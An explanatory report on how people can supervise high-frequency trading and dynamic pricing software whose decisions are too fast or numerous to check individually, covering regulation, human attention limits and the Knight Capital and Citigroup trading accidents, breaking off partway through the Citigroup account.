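# Human oversight of automated decisions too fast or too many to check: high-frequency trading and dynamic pricing

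## What are high-frequency trading and dynamic pricing, and what does supervising them mean?

High-frequency trading is computerised trading in which programs respond to market changes within thousandths or even millionths of a second, send very large numbers of orders and cancel most of them soon afterwards. Dynamic pricing means changing prices often, usually with software, as demand, stock or competitors' prices change. Online shops, airlines and ride-hailing companies all do it. High-frequency trading is part of finance, while dynamic pricing is mostly used in retail, and different authorities regulate them, but both raise the same problem of supervision. Software makes decisions too fast, or makes too many, for a firm's staff to examine each one, and the people who run the firm still have to answer for the results.

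### One order, from signal to trade

Most share trading takes place on order books, which are exchanges' lists of offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a match. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) found that on-book trading made up about 75–80% of trading volume in European shares between 2022 and 2025. The two basic kinds of order are limit orders, which specify a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, and market orders, which specify only a quantity and take the best prices available.

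Suppose the cheapest offers to sell a share are 300 shares at €10.01 and 500 at €10.02, and the highest bid to buy is €10.00. A trading firm's program receives a signal that the price of a futures contract on the whole share index has just risen. In past data, such rises came a moment before a rise in this share, so the program generates an order to buy 400 shares. The order must first pass the firm's pre-trade controls, which automatically test things such as its size and price, before it goes to the exchange. A limit order at €10.01 would trade at once against the 300 shares on offer, and the other 100 would join the order book as a new bid at €10.01. A market order would buy 300 shares at €10.01 and 100 at €10.02. When several orders wait at the same price, the earliest trades first. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues,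 2026) sets out these rules for the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, and most share exchanges work similarly.

The 300 shares at €10.01 may well have come from a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell throughout the day with its own money at prices it sets. It hopes to buy at €10.00, sell at €10.01 and keep the difference, which traders call the spread. The futures signal is a danger to the market maker because, once the index has risen, its offer at €10.01 is too cheap. Its program will try to cancel the offer before the buyer's order arrives. The side with the lower latency, meaning the shorter delay between an event and the system's response, wins this race. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research that valued the average race at just over half a tick, a tick being the smallest price step the exchange allows. With margins that thin, a market maker can't wait for staff to approve every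 cancellation, because it would keep selling at out-of-date prices.

High-frequency trading firms both supply liquidity (how much people can buy or sell at once without moving the price far) and use it up. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) trained statistical models on Nasdaq records that identify fast firms' trades, then estimated both kinds of trading in 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in trading that supplies liquidity was associated with spreads 28% lower, and the same increase in trading that uses it up with spreads 38% higher. The researchers warn against reading these as precise causal effects. Still, if the direction is right, a rule that slowed every program equally would hold back some trading that lowers the cost of buying and selling shares, along with some that raises it.

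Guo and colleagues also illustrate how little of this a person can see. They rebuilt the order book for shares in the battery maker CATL message by message and counted 22 updates within 50 milliseconds on 10 October 2025. The trading apps that ordinary Chinese investors use refresh every three to six seconds. That burst came at a busy moment, but even on average, the best bid or offer changed between 1.3 and 7.1 times a second in the first hour of trading, depending on the size of the company. An investor whose app refreshes every three seconds therefore misses roughly 4 to 21 changes in the best price between refreshes. Trading in China is also comparatively slow, because its exchanges watch closely for rapid ordering and high cancellation rates, and investors generally cannot resell shares on the day they buy them.

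### What the law counts as algorithmic and high-frequency trading

The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) defines algorithmic trading as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it once it is in the market. The definition, as given in ESMA's *Article 4 Definitions*, excludes systems that only choose the trading venue or only confirm and process orders.

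In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, ESMA says that the definition still covers trading in which a trader must authorise each order before it goes out, if an algorithm set the order's terms. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that no algorithm handles the execution. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception.

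High-frequency trading is a narrower category, and a firm's technique must have three features to fall into it:

- infrastructure meant to minimise latency, such as co-location, where a firm places its own servers next to the exchange's;
- a system that initiates, generates, routes or executes orders without human intervention in the individual order or trade;
- a high rate of messages during the day, whether orders, quotes or cancellations.

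Secondary legislation sets a numerical threshold for the last of these. In the UK version, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 19 High frequency algorithmic trading technique*, it is an average of at least two messages a second in any one instrument on a venue. The alternative, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Algorithmic trading in commodity derivatives*, is four a second across all instruments on the venue, and the EU definition is the same. Two a second is a low threshold by industry standards, but over a trading day of eight and a half hours it comes to about 61,000 messages for one share.

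Under the middle feature on the list, trading is high-frequency in law only if no person is involved in the individual decision. A firm that had an employee approve every order would therefore stop being a high-frequency trader, though on ESMA's reading it would still be an algorithmic one. This means human approval of each order can't be a way to supervise high-frequency trading, because requiring it would amount to requiring firms to stop.

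### How much high-frequency trading there is

Ibikunle and colleagues point out that public data do not identify which orders come from high-frequency firms, so nobody outside the exchanges and regulators can measure their share of trading directly. Most of the available figures are old. In the Nasdaq sample that Ibikunle and colleagues used, which covers 120 stocks in 2009, high-frequency firms took liquidity in 33% of trading volume and supplied it in 25%. A trade between two high-frequency firms counts in both figures, so these firms took part in between 33% and 58% of volume.

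For Europe, the usual source is an ESMA study of 100 stocks in nine countries in May 2013. *Esma Struggles to Define HFT* (Flanagan, 2014) reports that high-frequency trading made up between 24% and 43% of the value traded. The range is wide because ESMA used two methods. *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*, in the trade journal WatersTechnology, explains that the lower figure counts only firms that identify themselves as pure high-frequency traders, which leaves out investment banks that trade the same way in some stocks. The other method looked at behaviour in each stock, including how long orders lasted before cancellation. An undated article in the same journal, *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, puts high-frequency trading at just over half of US share volume. These figures are enough to establish that high-frequency trading is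 a large part of the market on both continents, but not whether it has grown since.

Message counts are much more recent and matter more for supervision. The ESMA sample of 2013 contained 456 million messages for 10.5 million trades, about 43 messages for each trade. CAT LLC, a company jointly owned by the US exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, runs the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders in US shares and options. Its *Comment Letter on Concept Release* (2026) reports an average of 788 billion events a day in the first quarter of 2026 and a peak of 1.1 trillion. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, approved the plan in 2016, its cost estimates assumed 58 billion records a day. If all 788 billion events fell within the six and a half hours of the regular session, they would arrive at about 34 million a second. FINRA's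 *Key Statistics* also show growth, with the market events it processed rising from 315.4 billion a day in 2020 to 716.0 billion in 2024.

These totals cover every kind of trader, and a single order produces several events. The trail follows an order from inception through routing, cancellation, modification or execution, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026). The totals are therefore a poor measure of high-frequency trading, but they do measure how much material faces anyone who wants to check what the programs have done.

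### Dynamic pricing and its three forms

Retail pricing software comes in three forms, which raise different questions for a supervisor even though a single retailer may combine them.

The simplest pricing software follows competitors. A seller gives a program, often called a repricer, a rule such as "stay one cent below the cheapest rival", and the program resets the price whenever a rival changes its own. Peterson's *Amazon Changed The Price Of An Item 8 Times In A Single Day* described a wireless router whose price on Amazon moved between $185 and $200 eight times within 24 hours. The data came from 360pi, a firm that sold price monitoring to retailers and whose marketing chief said Amazon aspired to be "the fastest follower of the price leader". To check a repricer, a person needs to know its rule and whether the competitor's price it used was correct.

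Other software estimates demand from past sales, predicting how many units customers would buy at each possible price. It then picks the price that best serves the seller's aim, which may be profit or clearing stock before a season ends. The checker has no short rule to read, so they have to judge whether the estimate was sound, and a price that looks strange may be right.

Surveillance pricing means setting a price for a person or group using personal data about them, such as where they live or what they bought before. Two customers may get different prices for the same item at the same moment, so an outsider learns little from seeing one price, and a check has to begin with the seller's own records of who received which price and why. With the other two forms, customers who look at the same moment normally see the same price, so a journalist or competitor can collect prices and compare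 them.

The most commonly quoted figure for price changes by a large retailer is 2.5 million a day for Amazon, and it comes from a vendor's publicity. Profitero's *Amazon makes more than 2.5 million daily price changes* (2013), a press release dated 9 December 2013 from a firm that sells price monitoring, compared that figure with just over 50,000 changes by Best Buy and Walmart in the whole of November. TeleRead, a site about electronic books, advised readers at the time to be sceptical of the figure, since Profitero was also keen to explain why retailers needed to monitor their rivals. A second vendor, 360pi, estimated that Amazon made more than 3 million changes a day in November 2013 and repriced 15–18% of its range every day in March 2014, according to figures published by Retail Customer Experience. The two similar estimates make "millions a day" believable for 2013, but both firms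 had the same commercial interest, 360pi worked from a sample of products, and neither number came from Amazon. Neither estimate is reliable evidence of how often prices change in 2026.

Taken at face value, 2.5 million changes a day is about 29 a second for one company. The US share market is far busier, and its orders last for much less time than a retail price. The router's price changed eight times in a day, or about once every three hours. A shop employee could have looked at every change if the router had been the only product. Retail pricing decisions are mainly too many to check, while high-frequency trading decisions are also too fast, a problem that hiring more people cannot solve.

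### Four ways to supervise

Case-by-case approval means that a person must agree to each decision before it takes effect. It is the most demanding form of oversight because every decision must wait for a person's full attention. A high-frequency trader cannot use it at all. If a retailer's staff took ten seconds over each price, 2.5 million changes a day would keep almost 900 people busy on eight-hour shifts, and ten seconds is hardly enough to judge whether a price makes sense. A retailer can still require approval for a few decisions, such as very large price changes.

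In live monitoring, the system acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it. The person has to pay attention for as long as the system runs, and needs a display that condenses thousands of actions into a few figures and a way to stop the system at once. In trading, the way to stop it is a kill switch, which cancels all or some of a firm's waiting orders in one step. How much damage a fault does depends largely on how quickly the person notices that something is wrong, works out what it is and acts. At the largest scale, software does the monitoring too. In PYMNTS's *NYSE Sees Record Message Volumes as AI Fuels Trading*, Lynn Martin, president of the New York Stock Exchange, put a peak day in April 2025 at 1.2 trillion messages and said of monitoring them, "We can't do that with a bunch of humans." The exchange uses surveillance programs to pick out irregular behaviour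 in the messages.

After-the-fact review removes the time pressure, because people examine records of decisions the system has already carried out and can spend weeks on a few seconds of trading. They need a complete record, which is expensive to compile in a fragmented market. The US audit trail exists because the SEC found after the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden plunge and recovery in share prices, that the records of the time did not allow a full analysis of the day. The audit trail's budget for 2026 is about $147 million. Regulators get the raw data two days after the trade date and, after six days, a version that links all the events of each order. The *CAT Fact Sheet* (2025) from Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, argues that the SEC has no other way to oversee trading in which firms cancel quotes within microseconds. That is probably true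 of detecting misconduct by a firm that spreads its orders over several exchanges. But after-the-fact review can lead only to punishment, compensation or a correction to the program for next time, because the trades have already happened and, in retail, the customers have already paid.

The remaining option is to fix limits in advance and let a machine enforce them. A trading firm sets a maximum order size, and its pre-trade controls block anything larger. A retailer sets a price guardrail, meaning a floor, a ceiling or a largest permitted step, and the pricing software must stay within it. Enforcement takes almost no time and covers every decision. People choose the limits beforehand and revise them whenever the market or the software changes enough to make them wrong. However, a limit stops only what somebody thought to forbid. A guardrail of 10% a day, for example, blocks a price that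 doubles overnight but allows one that rises by 9% every day for a week.

Firms combine these forms. The European Central Bank's 2019 overview of the EU rules, *Algorithmic trading*, lists controls before the trade, real-time monitoring of the market, controls after the trade and a kill function. It also lists human approval, but only of the algorithm, before the firm starts using it.

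## Why can people not check the decisions one by one?

People can't approve decisions one by one in fast trading and mass pricing, for four reasons. The decisions come too fast, and there are too many of them. People can't stay attentive to a stream in which almost nothing goes wrong, and a single decision often holds too little information to judge. Solving one of these problems leaves the others. A retailer could remove the time pressure by holding back every new price for an hour, but its staff would still have to read all the prices.

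### Speed

Suppose, for illustration, that a trading program sends 10,000 messages a second, and that a trader waiting for one warning light, with a finger already on the stop button, takes a quarter of a second to press it. By then, 2,500 more messages have left the firm.

A quarter of a second is a generous estimate of a trader's reaction time, because it allows for a reflex but no thought. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, note that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. They add that in many activities, the quickest anyone can notice such a cue and physically react is about one second. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, cite research in which traders' systems responded to new quotes on Nasdaq within two to three milliseconds.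 At 2.5 milliseconds per response, a program can react 100 times in a row in a quarter of a second, each time to the results of its previous action. These figures are more than a decade old, and trading firms still compete to reduce their latency.

How much a fault costs depends on how long it runs. Let r be the most that a faulty program can lose in one second. The loss before somebody stops it can't exceed r multiplied by the running time, which is the time people take to detect the fault, decide what to do and carry out the decision:

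Loss before intervention ≤ r × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

In another illustration, a program can lose $10,000 a second. If an employee notices the fault after one minute, spends five minutes working out which program is responsible and whether to stop it, and needs 30 seconds to shut it down, the loss can reach $3.9 million. Halving the shutdown time would save at most $150,000, while a standing rule to stop the program first and investigate afterwards could save up to $3 million. The time spent noticing and deciding therefore matters much more than the speed of the shutdown. It ran to minutes when Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 sent out faulty orders. The $3.9 million also excludes losses after the program stops, when the firm may still hold shares it never meant to buy and can lose more while it sells them.

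Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an often-cited paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, helps explain why people take so long to decide. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system lacks that understanding and must act on very little information. Bainbridge concluded that people can shut a process down by hand if it can safely keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening, but that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. She wrote that "the process should not be built" if nobody can provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

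### Price spikes that end before anyone can react

Share prices sometimes jump and recover faster than a person can notice. Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves in which a stock ticked at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, about a dozen per trading day. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds, and moves lasting 100–200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900–1,000 milliseconds.

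The researchers also found that the sizes of events longer than a second fitted a power law, a pattern common in market prices in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion. As they included progressively shorter events, the power law stopped fitting. The published version of the study, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), describes this as an abrupt transition to an "all-machine phase", in which people can no longer intervene in real time.

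Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders each react to the last m price moves, and there are 2 to the power m + 1 distinct strategies. When people take part, traders use a long price history and varied strategies, so there are more strategies than traders and few traders act alike. Very fast programs have to be simple and use little history. If they use only the last three moves, the model has just 16 strategies, so 100 programs, for example, would average about six to a strategy. Programs with the same strategy buy or sell at the same moment, and the price jumps. Price fluctuations grow in proportion to N in this crowded market, but roughly with the square root of N when people take part, so four times as many traders would make the swings four times as large instead of about twice as large.

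Golub and colleagues blame market rules instead. They examined 5,140 such events that occurred between September and November 2008 or in May 2010, using the same size and duration tests. US rules protected only the best price displayed on each exchange, not the offers behind it. An intermarket sweep order allowed a broker to take the best offers on every exchange at once and then continue through the remaining offers on just one of them.

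Imagine that exchange A has 100 shares on offer at $10.01 and the next at $10.30, while exchange B has 100 at $10.01 and thousands more at $10.02. A sweep order could buy the shares at $10.01 on both exchanges and then pay $10.30 on A, even though B still had shares at $10.02. The price on A would jump by nearly 3% without any program reacting to another. Golub and colleagues found that 67.85% of the events fitted the pattern of sweep orders. Exchanges' automatic routing of ordinary orders accounted for 4.64%, and 27.51% fitted neither.

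For most of these events, the evidence for Golub's explanation is more direct, because trade records mark sweep orders, whereas Johnson's team inferred crowding from the shape of a distribution. Johnson's team had argued that a rule aimed at falling prices was unlikely to be the cause, because crashes and upward spikes were about equally common. That argument doesn't count against the rule on displayed prices, which works the same way in both directions. But the type of order doesn't reveal who sent it or why, and several programs with the same strategy could have sent sweep orders together. Golub and colleagues themselves thought high-frequency traders were the likely senders. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared events from different years and found that liquidity played the dominant role in producing them. That fits Golub's explanation, in which an order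 runs through a thin queue, but it doesn't rule out crowding.

The dispute affects the choice of remedy, since Johnson's team proposed adding traders with different strategies and Golub's suggested that regulators consider banning sweep orders. On either account, a person would have had little chance to step in, because the events in Golub's sample lasted 413 milliseconds on average. *Quantifying instabilities risks in subsecond algorithmic trading*, a paper for the UK government's Foresight project, says that a person with a big enough stop button could in principle halt a crash that took a few seconds, but not one that took less than a second. In 38% of Golub's events, traders cancelled the best displayed quote before the public data feed could report its removal, so anyone watching that feed would have seen a quote that no longer existed. People can respond only to the aftermath, which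 included a wider gap between the best bid and offer across all exchanges. The gap averaged 0.24% of the share price in the minute before an event and 0.58% in the minute after it.

### Volume

If a retailer changes a million prices a day and a person spends ten seconds checking each one, the checks take ten million seconds, or about 347 eight-hour shifts a day without breaks. Both the number of prices and the checking time are illustrative. A large company could hire that many people, but the work might not be worth paying for. At $20 an hour, a ten-second check costs more than five cents, and many repricing programs change prices by a single cent. In the US share and options markets, spending ten seconds on each of the audit trail's 788 billion daily events would take about 274 million shifts a day.

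Firms can review a selection of decisions instead, but two systems with similar error rates can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI programs that carry out long tasks, cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, probably because the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance. On a million decisions, the first system would need 96,000 more checks.

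When nobody knows where the errors are, checking decisions at random works well for common faults but takes many more checks for rare ones. If one price in 100 is wrong, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one bad price. If a fault affects one decision in 100,000, the same chance takes about 300,000 checks, because the probability that n checks all miss it is 0.99999 to the power n. At ten seconds each, those checks would fill 104 eight-hour shifts. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault on sight. A reviewer who overlooks half of them would need about 600,000 checks.

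Firms can do better by concentrating checks where the most money is at stake, or by having software pick out suspicious decisions. But software that looks for something very rare produces mostly false alarms, even if it is accurate. If 10 out of 10 million orders are harmful, a detector that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones also produces about 10,000 false alerts. Only about one alert in a thousand is real.

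That detector is still useful, because it reduces the number of orders to search from 10 million to about 10,000. But at two minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes nearly 42 shifts, and regulators have found trading firms with backlogs of alerts that nobody had reviewed. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless order in a million. A firm can usually reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector will then miss some harmful orders.

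### Attention

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each alert gets through 240 in an eight-hour shift. If one alert in a thousand is real, the reviewer sees a real one about every four working days and dismisses the rest. People are bad at this sort of work. The regular US trading session lasts six and a half hours, but Bainbridge, citing experiments published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information "on which very little happens".

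Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for unlikely faults, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm itself stops working. Making operators write a log was a traditional way to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Something similar has happened on railways, where drivers must press a pedal or button at intervals to prove that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) describes early studies in which drivers learned to do this by habit, even when they were no longer paying proper attention to the journey. An employee who presses an "approve" button hundreds of times a day could easily form the same kind of habit.

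Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency, meaning too little checking of an automatic system, arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the system for attention. Employees who watch a trading or pricing program while also answering clients are in this position. Their attention can drift when little happens on the screen, but giving them more to do also draws their attention away from it.

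Better software doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites research showing that as a firm automates more of its routine work, that work improves, but people become considerably worse at monitoring for failures and reacting to them. One cause is lack of practice. Bainbridge pointed out that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost the skills needed to take over, and will probably have to do so when something unusual has gone wrong. She thought the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely step in.

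### Understanding

Even an alert reviewer with plenty of time may not be able to tell a good decision from a bad one. An order to buy 400 shares at €10.01 looks the same whether the signal behind it is sound or comes from a broken data feed. To judge the order, the reviewer would have to reconstruct the signal, the state of the order book and why the program placed the order. Bainbridge argued that if people can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than they can and weigh more factors more precisely, so no operator can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. People could keep up only if the computer used methods and worked at a pace they could follow, but a high-frequency trading firm that accepted those limits would lose trades to faster competitors.

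A reviewer who can't judge the decisions well may do harm by overruling good ones. If 10 of 1,000 decisions are faulty, and a reviewer corrects 8 of them but wrongly changes 2% of the 990 sound ones, the number of bad decisions rises from 10 to about 22. When only one decision in 100,000 is faulty, even a reviewer who catches every fault adds more errors than they remove if they overrule more than about one sound decision in 100,000. But blocking a harmless order may cost a firm a few cents, while letting through a disastrous one may cost it millions, so review can still make sense for the largest orders.

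People probably fail more often by agreeing too easily. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to give too little weight to evidence against it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people could judge an AI model that they knew was usually, but not always, correct. In one experiment, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions outside their expertise, before and after a conversation with a model that got 75% of the questions right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy where the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's long answers online, and one group also had guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even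 when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study that had more encouraging results, and concluded that its participants had probably done well because they knew things the model did not. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2020 study in which even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI program's wrong answer.

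In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check code written by an AI program. Each of the 36 participants worked on programming tasks under three conditions: the code was correct, had a hidden defect that passed the automatic tests, or had a defect that made the tests fail. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, pulse, and mouse and keyboard use. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when a test failed, but they often missed the hidden defects and were still highly confident. Many had put effort into checking but ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

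None of these participants supervised trading or pricing software, and *Looks Fine to Me* had a small sample. But they had only a few outputs to check and could spend far longer than ten seconds on each, so a pricing clerk with 2,880 prices to approve in a shift is unlikely to do better. Dissanayake and colleagues' work also suggests that a record of clicks or time spent on a screen is poor evidence that someone has checked the decisions.

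Many laws nonetheless rely on a human reviewer. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. The evidence suggested that people could not do the job the policies gave them. The policies also created a false sense of security, which made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and their suppliers to avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposes moving the main check to before adoption, when an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval. Still, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in US rules on government AI.

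Green's demand for evidence applies equally well to companies, although he wrote about public agencies, whose decisions may concern one identifiable person, and a trading firm has no voters to consult. A bank or retailer that claims its staff check a program's decisions could test the claim by planting known faults and counting how many the staff find.

### Supervising limits and patterns

The usual reply is that people can supervise decisions without seeing each one. Bainbridge herself thought an operator could monitor a computer's decisions at "some meta-level", by judging whether they were broadly acceptable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term "over the loop" for a similar arrangement, in which people set the system's objectives and review its overall performance. A pricing manager can't read a million price changes, but can check how many products now sell below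 cost, how large the biggest changes were and how often the software hit a price limit. A trading supervisor can follow a program's total holdings, its losses so far that day and how fast it sends orders.

At trading speed, a machine must enforce the limits. If an automatic control stops the program that loses $10,000 a second once it has lost $50,000, the program runs for only five seconds. The supervisor would need six and a half minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and act. With the control in place, the supervisor exercises judgement beforehand, by choosing the $50,000 limit. When setting limits, people are also most likely to know things the software does not, such as that a supplier is about to correct a wrong price list, or that a storm has made last month's sales a poor guide to this week's demand.

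Checking summary figures instead of single decisions works best where the harm adds up to a figure that someone is watching, as trading losses do. It works less well for rare errors, because ten wrong prices in a million barely move an average. Unless those prices break a limit, the customers who paid them may be the only people to notice. Summary figures can also show a problem too late. Bainbridge warned that an automatic system may hide a developing failure by compensating for it, until the trend is beyond control. For instance, a pricing program could keep total sales steady by cutting prices a little further every day, and a manager who watched only the sales figure would not notice until the profit had gone.

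## What happens when one firm's trading program goes wrong?

On 1 August 2012, a fault in the order system of Knight Capital, a US broker and market maker, sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed a number into the wrong box, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of European shares in 14 minutes. Regulators investigated both accidents and published long accounts that give the times of many of the events and describe what staff could see.

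### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Many of its orders went through a program called SMARS, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. A program like this must count the shares it has bought so that it stops once the child orders have filled the parent order, for example one for 1,000 shares.

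Power Peg, an old feature of SMARS, relied on such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders endlessly if anything had switched it on.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. "Yes" now meant that the order belonged to the new scheme, but on a server that had only the old code, it would still start Power Peg. Knight installed the new code on its servers in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight.

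The accident was easiest to prevent at this stage. Knight was not yet losing money, and a colleague who compared the eight servers would have found the one that didn't match. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the accident.

At 8:01 a.m. on the day of the launch, as SMARS processed some customers' orders for pre-market trading, another Knight system began sending automatic emails to a group of staff. The emails named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30.

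Staff therefore had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. Anyone who did read them might still have missed the problem, because "disabled" sounds reassuring to someone who doesn't know that the firm had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier. A programmer who did know would have had good reason to ask why the name appeared on the day new code went live in the same system.

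**9:30 a.m.** The market opened. Seven servers handled the new scheme's orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg on 212 small customer orders and kept sending child orders for each. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but could not send this information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, the child orders produced more than 4 million executions (completed trades), covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is about 1,500 executions a second and nearly 19,000 for each customer order.

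Senior staff noticed almost at once that something was wrong, because large holdings were building up in the "33 Account". Knight used this account to hold positions from several sources temporarily, including trades that its systems couldn't match to an open customer order, so nobody could quickly tell where the new holdings came from. The monitoring screen, PMON, showed holdings but not the limits on them, so the person watching had to know each limit by heart. It gave no automatic alerts, and its figures ran late and became inaccurate when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

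The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to a control that blocked further orders, so it relied on somebody remembering it. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it now had to buy back. At the average pace over the 45 minutes, these positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. If the limit had blocked further orders automatically, the accident would probably have been too small for anyone outside the firm to hear about.

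Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Only that code had kept the reused flag from starting Power Peg, so new customer orders now set off the same fault on those servers too. It was natural to suspect the new code, since a system that fails on the day of a change has usually failed because of the change.

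Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the erroneous orders, whatever was causing them. It would also have interrupted service to customers, which may explain some of the hesitation, but waiting would have cost customers much less than it cost Knight.

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second. It didn't build up quite that evenly, because much of it depended on the prices at which Knight could later sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold, and its own orders had distorted those prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of these, it accounted for over half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors who traded in those 45 minutes got better or worse prices as a result.

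### Why nothing stopped Knight's orders automatically

Knight had automatic checks, but most of them examined orders before they reached SMARS. The 212 customer orders were sound at that point, and the fault arose afterwards. SMARS had its own check, which limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best price in the market. The limit did not apply to these orders, because they had arrived before the opening for use in the opening auction, and it did not restrict how many times SMARS could repeat an order. According to the SEC, Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Even a crude comparison would have revealed the fault, because 212 small orders went in and millions came out.

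The firm had not built an automatic stop for the router, although one of its trading groups already had a control that shut down certain strategies when they went past their profit-and-loss limits.

Knight had also reviewed its controls in 2011, when the US market access rule came into force, requiring brokers to keep automatic risk limits on their orders. Staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Because the review covered only existing controls, it couldn't identify missing ones, and it didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

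In October 2011, Knight had a smaller accident. After a weekend test, one of its market-making desks was still using the test data when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The loss might have prompted Knight to look for other systems that could send out bad orders, but it only changed that one system and added an item to a checklist. Ten months later, it lost about 60 times as much through another system that could send out bad orders.

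The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's parent company combined with another firm, GETCO, in July 2013. That October, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about what it had lost every 70 seconds, on average, during the faulty trading. It did so without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and risk controls.

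### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's accident began with a person, not faulty code. Two UK regulators investigated it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that checks that banks are financially sound. The times below are London times and come from each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024).

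**8:47 to 8:54 a.m.** It was a public holiday in the UK. Citigroup had received a request to sell futures on an index of shares worldwide, and a trader set out to hedge some of the resulting exposure by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool that traders could use to work out the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system.

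The system had two boxes for the size of the order, one for a dollar value and one for a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created 349 share orders worth $444 billion in total, more than 7,600 times what the trader intended.

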